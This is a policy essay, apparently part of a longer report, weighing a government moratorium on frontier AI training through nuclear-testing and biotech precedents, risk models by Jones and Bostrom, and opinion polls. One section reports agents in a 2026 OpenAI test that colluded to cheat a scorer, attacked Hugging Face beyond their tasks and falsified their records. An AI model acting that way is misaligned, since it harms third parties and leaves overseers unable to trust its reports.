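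Time magazine reported in 1959 that Eisenhower extended the suspension of nuclear testing by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. When the extension ran out, he declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any test in advance. In February 1960 France, which had not joined the suspension, tested its first bomb. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the pressure on Eisenhower and then Kennedy to resume testing. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the suspension was delaying weapons development and endangering the country.

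The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing first, announcing its decision on the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, and testing a bomb on 1 September. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 31 Soviet tests in three months, including the largest explosion in history. The United States resumed underground testing within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962. A country that prepares in secret can therefore gain a lead of several months over one that waits, even if everyone sees the first explosion.

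The 34-month halt in nuclear testing gave negotiators time to find out which limits they could check. They never agreed on how many inspections an underground ban would need, so the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where detection was easier, and allowed them to continue underground.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty lasted because it was less restrictive than a full ban and still allowed underground tests. It greatly reduced fallout, but both superpowers carried out more tests after signing it than before. France and China did not join. The National Security Archive (2013) found that underground tests on both sides sometimes leaked radioactive material across borders, and that the two governments avoided criticising each other in public about possible breaches.

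### Where the comparison with AI fails

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Nuclear tests | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial stakes | Small in 1974 | Small | Small | Very large |
| Who had to stop | Laboratories in a small new field | 21 federally funded projects | Three governments | A few leading companies, and more as training gets cheaper |
| How outsiders could tell | Publications and colleagues | Grant applications | Seismographs and air samples | Chip records, power use and inspections |
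| Military value | Uncertain | Limited | Very high | High |

Stopping could have hurt the careers of the biologists of 1974, but they had almost no business to lose. Herbert Boyer, who signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, after the pause had ended. AI companies already have customers, investors and very expensive data centres, and their funding is mostly private, so the government could not stop them just by withholding grants.

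Large training runs are easier to find than a biologist's experiment but much easier to disguise than a nuclear explosion in the air. Because training runs have military value, the halt in nuclear testing is the most worrying precedent. Throughout that halt, military leaders on one side wanted to resume testing, but the other side did so first.

*The Closing Window* treats the later START treaties as a model for inspections, but inspectors under those treaties counted weapons that both sides already had. A halt on AI would freeze one country's lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and cites a warning that rivals will not see such an arrangement as fair if it locks in one nation's advantage.

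### What should start a halt

A halt on AI could begin when a law takes effect, after an accident, or when an official finds that models have become too dangerous. Waiting for an accident makes it easier to win political support, but the accident may have little to do with the activity the government stops. The 2014 mishaps involved careless handling of anthrax and bird flu, but the pause that followed stopped scientists from enhancing viruses and did not address how they handled them. A court blocked the deepwater drilling moratorium partly because of a similar mismatch.

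A finding based on tests could come before anyone got hurt. For example, the law might impose a general halt if models from two different developers both evaded the same safeguards in independent tests. Failures in both developers' models would be evidence that the problem was not just one company's mistake. But companies might then avoid looking for the problem, so the law would have to make the tests compulsory.

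### A fixed date or a safety condition

Finke examined treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit clauses deal with countries that want to leave early. Drafters of an AI halt therefore have little precedent for specifying when it has served its purpose and should end.

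It is easy to verify that a fixed end date has arrived, but the danger may be just as great on that date. Finke adds that developers who expect the halt to lapse will use the time to prepare for a burst of development. If the government has funded no safety research and built no inspection system by then, it will have delayed the danger without reducing it.

A safety condition addresses the danger directly, but it may be impossible to meet. Finke suggests several tests, including mathematical proof that a model obeys its safety requirements, a full account of the concepts it uses to produce its answers, and resistance to people trying to make it misbehave. Finke thinks none would be enough alone. In one experiment Finke cites, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours on a protected system, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the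 public, several people succeeded within five days.

Even a perfect test score can prove little. If a system has a probability p of failing each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So 3,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. These figures assume that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful if a model can tell the two apart.

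A halt on training can also be hard to end, because nobody can test a model that the law forbids anyone to build. Evidence from smaller models may not settle whether larger ones would be safe, so if the law requires proof about the larger ones, the halt may never end. California's nuclear-plant moratorium has a similar problem. It began in 1976 and remains in place because there is still no permanent way to dispose of the waste.

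The condition for ending a moratorium can also depend on officials rather than science. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would last until a new department had staff and rules. Writing rules can take longer than planned, as it did in the gain-of-function suspension of 2025, when officials missed a four-month deadline.

### Who certifies, and who votes

At Asilomar, the scientists who wanted to do the experiments also decided when it was safe to resume. They understood the work better than anyone else, but they had an obvious interest in resuming it. Similarly, many of the people who best understand frontier models work for or own shares in the companies that sell them.

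A council of independent experts would have less of a conflict of interest. Finke considers asking such a council to estimate whether ending the halt would substantially raise the chance of a catastrophe over a period such as 25 years. But governments might weigh unemployment or military risks differently from the council, and would be reluctant to join an agreement that let it overrule them. It seems better for the council to publish findings on narrower questions, such as whether a particular safeguard works, and leave the decision to elected politicians.

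For an international agreement, Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the member countries could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could withdraw on four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as a non-member catching up. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build. That is much longer than the notice of about two days that the Soviet Union gave in 1961, but a country could still prepare before giving notice.

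A five-year wait for the conditions is much longer than the 19 months that an agreement lasts in Gan's main example, so the organisation should probably publish a first draft within a year.

How long a national halt lasts depends heavily on what happens if the legislature does nothing. If the halt expires unless Congress renews it, supporters usually need 60 Senate votes and the president's signature to continue it. If it continues until Congress repeals it, opponents need the same to end it. Either way, a minority can get its preferred outcome by blocking a vote. Congress could instead guarantee a simple-majority vote on a set date, as it has for some trade agreements. Short renewals would let Congress respond to new evidence, but Eisenhower's two-month extension suggests that they also give opponents frequent chances to end the halt.

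*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) discusses a much longer moratorium, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposed ban until 2050 on research that might create conscious AI. The paper leaves open which developments should change the ban's scope, end it early or extend it. A law lasting that long would need to answer that question from the start, because legislators in 2026 cannot know much about the AI of 2050.

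### Resuming in stages

Governments do not have to lift all restrictions at once. Finke would raise the compute limit step by step, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would allow more kinds of AI work as people came to understand the systems better. After Asilomar, biologists also eased restrictions gradually, starting with strict containment and relaxing it as evidence accumulated.

With AI, the first step might require a lower compute limit than the one in force when the halt began. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After two years, developers could get the same capability with a ninth of the compute, about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the regulator wanted to allow the equivalent of three times the original compute, the new limit should be about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Tripling the old limit to 3 × 10^25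 FLOP would allow the equivalent of 27 times the original compute.

At each step, the regulator could let one or two closely monitored projects train at the new limit before everyone else. Evaluators would then have a real model to test. If the model failed the tests, the regulator could keep the old limit for other developers and have the project lock up or delete the weights. This would make it possible to meet the condition for resuming, but it would also allow a few training runs that might be dangerous.

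## What a delay would gain and what it would cost

Even a halt that governments could enforce and later lift might not be worth having. The case for one needs four premises:

1. If developers keep training more capable models at the present pace, there is a serious chance of catastrophe.
2. Safety research and public institutions would lower that chance if they had more time.
3. A halt would give them the time.
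4. The reduction in risk is worth more than the benefits people lose by waiting.

Whether a delay is justified depends on how much it would reduce the risk as well as on how large the risk is. A year's halt could be justified if it removed most of a 1% risk, but might not be if it left a 50% risk unchanged.

### Evidence of danger from 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they discovered they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. About 700 of those agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

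The agents were trying to cheat. Each task asked for a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent has broken into its target, but some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate any flag. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got it, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They joined in the attack although they recognised that it went beyond their assigned tasks. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task because the results would help the others. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsified passages.

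The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that current agents will cooperate to break rules. It is weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe, because the agents were trying to raise their score, not gain power, though a more capable group that behaved the same way could do far more damage in pursuit of an equally trivial goal. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and had to let the company redact non-public information. One of them calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence.

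Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models also broke into real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. These incidents look more like accidents than rule-breaking.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought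 the company's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment.

That reasoning supports the first premise more than the word "low" suggests. If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, a stronger one will lack that protection.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed in November that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled, but the estimate is uncertain, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also warned that the speed-up might apply only to tasks that are easy to grade, according to Chan and Huamani's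 *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

### Researchers who think catastrophe unlikely

Many experts put the risk much lower than supporters of a halt do. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. "Superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, gave 0.38%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control.

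The superforecasters have underestimated AI. They gave it about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. They could still be right about extinction, which also depends on how people respond to the danger. But even a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 31 million expected deaths in a population of 8.2 billion, so a low estimate does not by itself defeat the case for a delay.

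The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity. They expect organisations to take decades to change how they work, which leaves time for ordinary safeguards to develop. Their argument is more convincing for hospitals and law firms than for AI companies, which already use their models to build the next ones.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive. Losing control of an AI could be terrible without causing extinction, so estimates of "catastrophe" and estimates of extinction are not interchangeable.

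### What safety researchers can do with existing models

Much of the work needed after the July break-in can be done without a stronger model. OpenAI's agents communicated through a package store that does not isolate its users, and engineers can fix that now. Anthropic's search for incidents suggests that it has a backlog too. It disclosed three break-ins in July, then in August found a fourth from January, which it had overlooked because its first search missed some transcripts. It had released more capable models in the meantime. A halt would have given it time for a thorough search like the later one, which covered about 481 million transcripts.

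Outside researchers can also use existing models to test monitoring systems, study deception and trace how a model reaches its answers. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of access to finished models in their investigation, and most proposed moratoria would still permit such access.

Other problems appear only in more capable models. Researchers can learn little from a weak model that cannot tell a test from real use about how a stronger one behaves when it can. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that the relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

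Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system close to superintelligence, because they could then study the system itself and use its abilities to speed up safety work. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, about a year of fast progress, several years of moderate progress, and very slow progress after that. If he is right, the best time to pause is after training such a system but before deploying it widely, which is later than a moratorium on training would start.

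The windfall is an assumption in Bostrom's model, and no one has measured it. It also depends on developers keeping the system contained while they study it, and OpenAI's agents escaped during this kind of testing. A compromise would be to halt for a year or so to fix containment and monitoring, then train stronger models in small steps. A ten-year halt looks much harder to defend on safety grounds, because researchers might run out of useful things to learn from old models.

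A halt does not guarantee that anyone uses the time well. A company that cannot train new models has less reason to pay for safety research on future ones, and might move its researchers to products. Governments could require or fund the work, but would need to arrange this before the halt began. A one-sided halt also adds little safety if a rival builds the dangerous system anyway, as Gan's simulations illustrate.

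The doubling METR reports makes each year of delay matter more. Anthropic made about as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023, so a one-year halt now might hold back as much progress as a two-year halt would have then. People would have more time to prepare for those capabilities but would also wait longer for the benefits.

### The overhang objection

If a moratorium stops large training runs while chip production and research continue, developers can use all the accumulated chips and methods at once when it ends. Bostrom warns that the resulting jump could be riskier than steady progress, because people would have had no chance to learn from the systems in between. In the extreme case, the halt lasts until consumer hardware can run or train a dangerous model, and governments can no longer control it.

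A rough calculation shows how large the jump could be. Suppose the chips available for training quadruple in power each year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold. After T years, developers can do the equivalent of 12^T times the original training run:

| What continues during the halt | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| New chips and better methods | 12 times | 144 times |
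| New chips only | 4 times | 16 times |
| Better methods only | 3 times | 9 times |
| No new chips, and methods take two years to improve threefold | 1.7 times | 3 times |

One reply is that an overhang makes progress more abrupt but doesn't make it arrive earlier than it would have without a halt. Suppose a dangerous capability would have arrived in January 2028, but a two-year halt starts in January 2027 and developers reach the capability six months after they resume. It then arrives in mid-2029, 18 months later than it would have. The sudden jump reduces the value of that extra time but may not eliminate it.

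Governments can also keep the overhang small. *The Closing Window* describes a halt in which governments track chip production and restrict research as well as training. A regulator could raise the compute limit in stages after the halt. Companies might order fewer chips if they could not train on them, though they would still want chips for running existing models.

These replies work, but they have drawbacks. The simplest moratorium, a fixed-term ban on large training runs, is the most exposed to the objection. Reducing the overhang means restricting factories and scientists as well, which costs more and intrudes further into people's work. Countries may also use a halt to prepare to resume, as the Soviet Union did before its burst of nuclear tests in 1961.

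### Other ways a halt could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could push development into military laboratories, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. The world would also be exposed for longer to the misuse of existing AI, and to other dangers that better AI might have reduced. A temporary halt could also become permanent without anyone formally deciding to make it so.

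Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. He thinks a government moratorium could last longer than it should, especially if it grows out of a political movement against AI. But he concedes that the leader is only a few months ahead, which leaves little time for the pause he prefers.

Some of these objections have weakened. In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would backfire partly because safety researchers need feedback from the strongest models. Those models mostly answered questions, but existing ones work as agents for days and sometimes break real rules, so researchers already have much more misbehaviour to study. The July break-in, which happened after Bostrom published his list, makes it harder to dismiss a halt as premature. Bostrom also feared that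 a push for a pause would make AI companies unite against it and play down the danger, but in September several of their leaders publicly supported going slower.

His worry about international competition has held up better, given President Trump's insistence on winning the race.

### Lost medicine, science and growth

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so that each year of delay means preventable deaths on this scale. The toll would be that high only if the technology prevented nearly all deaths. Doctors and scientists would still have today's models during a halt on frontier training, and the halt could exempt specialised medical models.

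Clinical trials make new treatments slow to arrive, and Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates. These lags postpone the harm from a halt without necessarily reducing it. If a cure would take ten years to reach patients, a one-year halt would make it eleven, and patients who needed it during that extra year would go without. A halt would also delay scientific discoveries that require a better model.

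The economic loss depends on how much AI would speed up growth. If AI would raise growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year, a one-year delay would leave people about 8% poorer in each later year than they would have been without it. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, that is roughly $3,200 in the first year. If AI would raise growth only to 3%, the loss would be about 1%. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured what a halt would cost. A sudden halt could also cause a recession, because companies have invested heavily in the expectation of better models.

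### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction faster growth can justify. In his simple model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a share g and brings a probability δ of ending humanity. It is worth continuing as long as

δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 in the United States and consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the cost is 6% and the benefit 10%, so people should continue. At a 2% risk the cost is 12%, and they should stop at once. Jones says plainly that he made up these risk figures.

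As people get richer, v rises because they value an extra dollar less and an extra year of life more. The parameter γ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ = 1 and the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ = 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

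A second model treats the danger as a single gamble at the start. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because consumption can improve a life only so much. Longer lives justify much more risk. The argument for hurrying therefore depends mainly on medical advances, and someone who expects AI to bring wealth but few cures should be very cautious.

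Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. If AI does not lower death rates, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy an enormous future. If AI halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in one of Jones's examples, where future people also live longer and the population grows faster as death rates fall. In another example, where the number of births is fixed, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

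Jones's calculations mostly compare using AI with not using it, so they do not directly show whether to wait. He notes that it may be best to delay while safety work lowers the risk. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to pauses, and after a later correction to the code, the results showed that some pauses were worthwhile. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many would consider it worse, and they should accept less risk than his tables allow.

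### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom begins with people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If launching it had a probability x of killing everyone, a launch would still raise life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%.

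This comparison assumes a choice between now and never, whereas a moratorium offers a choice between now and later. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

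| Fall in risk per year of safety work | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The percentages in the left-hand column are relative, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk down to 18%. Waiting is usually pointless if safety progress is very slow, and needn't be long if progress is very fast. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. A longer wait would also be reasonable if doctors learned to slow ageing without superintelligence.

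The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 implies about 200 million deaths in the first year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are not close to death. With realistic death rates, some of the cells marked "no delay" would probably show a short delay instead.

The case for delay also depends on who is deciding. Someone aged 85 or seriously ill has more reason to hurry than a healthy 20-year-old, and Jones's model implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people. Bostrom thinks that giving more weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch.

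The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his calculations and warns that other factors matter to the overall decision.

### A one-year delay worked through

Suppose developers could launch a superintelligence today with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a one-year halt would lower the risk to 9%. Suppose also that almost nobody would die after a successful launch. There are 8.2 billion people, and 62 million of them will die during a year of waiting.

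- **Launch today:** 90% of 8.2 billion is 7.38 billion expected survivors.
- **Wait a year:** 91% of the remaining 8.138 billion is about 7.406 billion.

Waiting a year saves about 26 million more people on average. If the year lowered the risk by only half a percentage point, waiting would save about 15 million fewer. Waiting breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.69 points.

Lost growth raises that figure. By Jones's rule, for someone with average American consumption today, being 8% poorer is as bad as a 1.3% risk of death (8 divided by 6). With γ = 2, the equivalent risk falls to about 0.4% after ten years of 10% growth, because people are much richer. With γ = 1, it stays above 1% for 20 years, which could be enough to reverse the answer.

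Future generations change the calculation much more. Suppose that, if humanity survives, 130 million people are born each year for the next thousand years. Extinction would then prevent 130 billion lives as well as ending 8.2 billion. Leaving lost growth aside, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least this much:

| Who counts, and what AI would do | Reduction needed |
|---|---|
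| People alive today; AI ends nearly all deaths | 0.69 points |
| People alive today; AI prevents half of all deaths | 0.34 points |
| Future people too; AI ends nearly all deaths | 0.04 points |
| The same, but AI would also remove a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.13 points |

The last row matters because waiting also carries risks for future people. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity during the halt, and a successful superintelligence might have prevented it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these background dangers against the danger of launching, and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could be rational even for humanity as a whole.

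In most cases, the conclusion therefore depends on how fast a halt is assumed to make AI safer. If a year of work removes a tenth of a 10% risk, the risk falls by one percentage point, which exceeds every threshold in the table. If it removes only a hundredth, the risk falls by 0.1 points, which is too little to justify the halt for people alive today, and enough for future generations only if other extinction risks are small. Even that gain could become a loss if a rival continues training or AI capabilities jump dangerously when the halt ends.

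## Whether the state should hold the power to stop AI development

Someone who thinks a year's delay would save lives may still not want a government to be able to order one, because officials could use the power badly or keep it long after the danger had passed. Others may want a legislature to have the option even though they think a halt today would be a mistake.

### Why a government and not the companies

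The main argument for state power is that AI companies put people at risk without their agreement, including people who have never used a chatbot. Some of the people building the technology think the risk is large. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, as saying that he and other researchers "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of that within a decade above 10%, though he thinks current models pose little risk.

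Lack of consent alone cannot settle the matter, though. Drivers and airlines also impose risks on people who never agreed to them, and a patient who dies waiting for a delayed treatment did not agree to the delay. Democracies usually let elected representatives decide how much risk is acceptable. The argument therefore supports giving the choice to a legislature, whether or not it chooses a halt. But the argument is incomplete, because Congress answers only to American voters and the rest of the world would share the danger.

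Companies have a conflict of interest when they judge their own safety, since they collect the revenue from a new model and outsiders would bear most of the harm from a disaster. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. It adds that no law yet requires a developer's precautions to be adequate.

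The threat of lawsuits makes companies more careful, but only about harms they could afford to pay for. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and courts award $10 million for each death. An accident that killed 100,000 people would bankrupt it. One that killed 100 million would cost it no more, and one that caused human extinction would leave nobody alive to bring a lawsuit.

OpenAI accepts part of this argument. Its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law says that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) replies that lawmakers would not meet that standard by ratifying proposals that companies had written, and that they would need their own experts.

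### What the polls found

Most Americans want AI development to go slower, but the number who want it to stop depends on the alternative that pollsters offer. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe, over no regulation by 63% to 17%. But they preferred mandatory safety standards over a ban by 66% to 21%.

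Three polls from September 2026 show the same sensitivity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results of a Politico survey, and IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) describes its answer options. Respondents to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) chose among four speeds, and El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports all four results. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about the Sanders–Casar bill.

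| Pollster and sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, 2,064 US adults | AI is advanced enough and further development should pause, or work on stronger models should continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac, US adults | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, slow down, keep the current pace, or speed up | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% speed up |
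| Data for Progress, more than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |

The 68% figure is probably the least informative, because the question combined two policies and offered no milder option. Many people chose a middle option when Quinnipiac offered one. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a CBS News survey of 2,051 adults conducted the same month, also found that very few wanted to stop AI completely.

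Support for a ban may be growing. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute found that 48% preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. Support was 15 points higher in June 2026, but the later question made clear that the ban would be temporary, which may explain some of the rise.

Advocacy groups also ask people whether they agree with a single statement. In the June survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe. People tend to agree with a statement when they are offered no alternative, so the forced-choice questions are better evidence.

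Mentioning China reduces support for caution in some polls but not in others. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). But Politico found Americans split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Nearly half of Trump's voters thought the United States should not yield to other countries even if staying ahead was risky.

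In 2024, 43% of Britons put responsible AI development first and 39% put staying at the frontier first (Center for Data Innovation, 2024). Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026) reports that by September 2026, 53% of Britons and Canadians would accept falling behind for the sake of safety. Most of these survey questions concern slower development or stricter rules, so the results probably overstate support for a halt that China ignores.

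Pollsters have mostly described the downside of caution as slower development or a lost lead, rather than as lower income or a later cure. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) reports on a survey in 11 countries that did vary the economic effects. Support for strict rules on AI at work fell sharply in scenarios where AI also created new jobs. Support for a halt might also fall if people thought they would lose something by it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, thinks people fear AI more than their experience of it justifies, since a third of the people in Politico's survey had rarely or never used it. *The Closing Window* warns that support for restraint could fall as people come to depend on AI, though job losses could increase it.

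The public is much clearer that companies should not set their own rules. Gallup found that only 16% of Americans would let each company do so, while 54% wanted the government to write rules and 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set. In October, about eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). These views give Congress a strong case for binding safety rules but a much weaker one for a general halt.

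### Whether officials know enough

Advocates of free markets have long argued that governments cannot know enough to direct an industry. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) that economics should show people "how little they really know about what they imagine they can design". An official who sets a limit on AI training has to guess which future models will be dangerous and what the world would lose without them.

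Khan shows that officials have little guidance, because experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI systems are improving their successors. Definitions can also take years to write. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials had not settled which incidents companies must report.

Companies don't know where the danger begins any more than governments do, so governments' ignorance is not a reason to leave the decision to companies. Governments also know some things that companies don't, such as classified intelligence about weapons. ARI would have regulators consult the developers' experts without letting companies write the rules. Publishing the criteria in advance would let outsiders find mistakes, and an automatic review date would limit how long a mistake lasted. Regulators need to know less to set a compute limit than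 to judge each model, but a compute limit stops more harmless work.

### Whether incumbents would shape the rules

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Airline regulation is the standard example. Between 1950 and 1974, the US Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications to start new domestic airlines and granted none.

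AI regulators would be easy to influence because they depend on the companies for information. OpenAI wants institutions that can update their standards as the technology changes. Khan points out that such a body has a lot of discretion, which the most technically capable company before it can keep trying to influence. Khan also compares compulsory audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leading developers.

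A moratorium would help incumbents because a company that had already trained a model above the limit could go on selling it, while nobody could legally train a competing model of the same size. This advantage would shrink as smaller companies improved their methods, but it could be valuable for a year or two. Congress could reduce it by taxing the extra profits or requiring the leaders to sell access to rivals on equal terms.

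On the other hand, a limit that applies to everyone leaves less for companies to lobby about than a licensing system does. Companies would lobby mainly for exemptions, so the law should have few. Khan proposes the usual rulemaking procedure as a remedy. That makes lobbying more visible, but a company can afford more lawyers to write public comments than a consumer group can.

### Political favour and retaliation

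A government could also use the power to reward its allies. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, imagines officials secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. It also imagines them holding back one company's model while approving that of a rival in which the president's family had invested. On civil liberties, it warns that officials might be "secretly demanding unconstitutional content directives" before they let a company release a model.

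These examples are hypothetical, and the think tank accepts that the June order against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But a federal judge found unlawful retaliation in the Pentagon's separate dispute with the company, though an appeals court upheld a related exclusion. A future administration could use the power for purposes other than safety.

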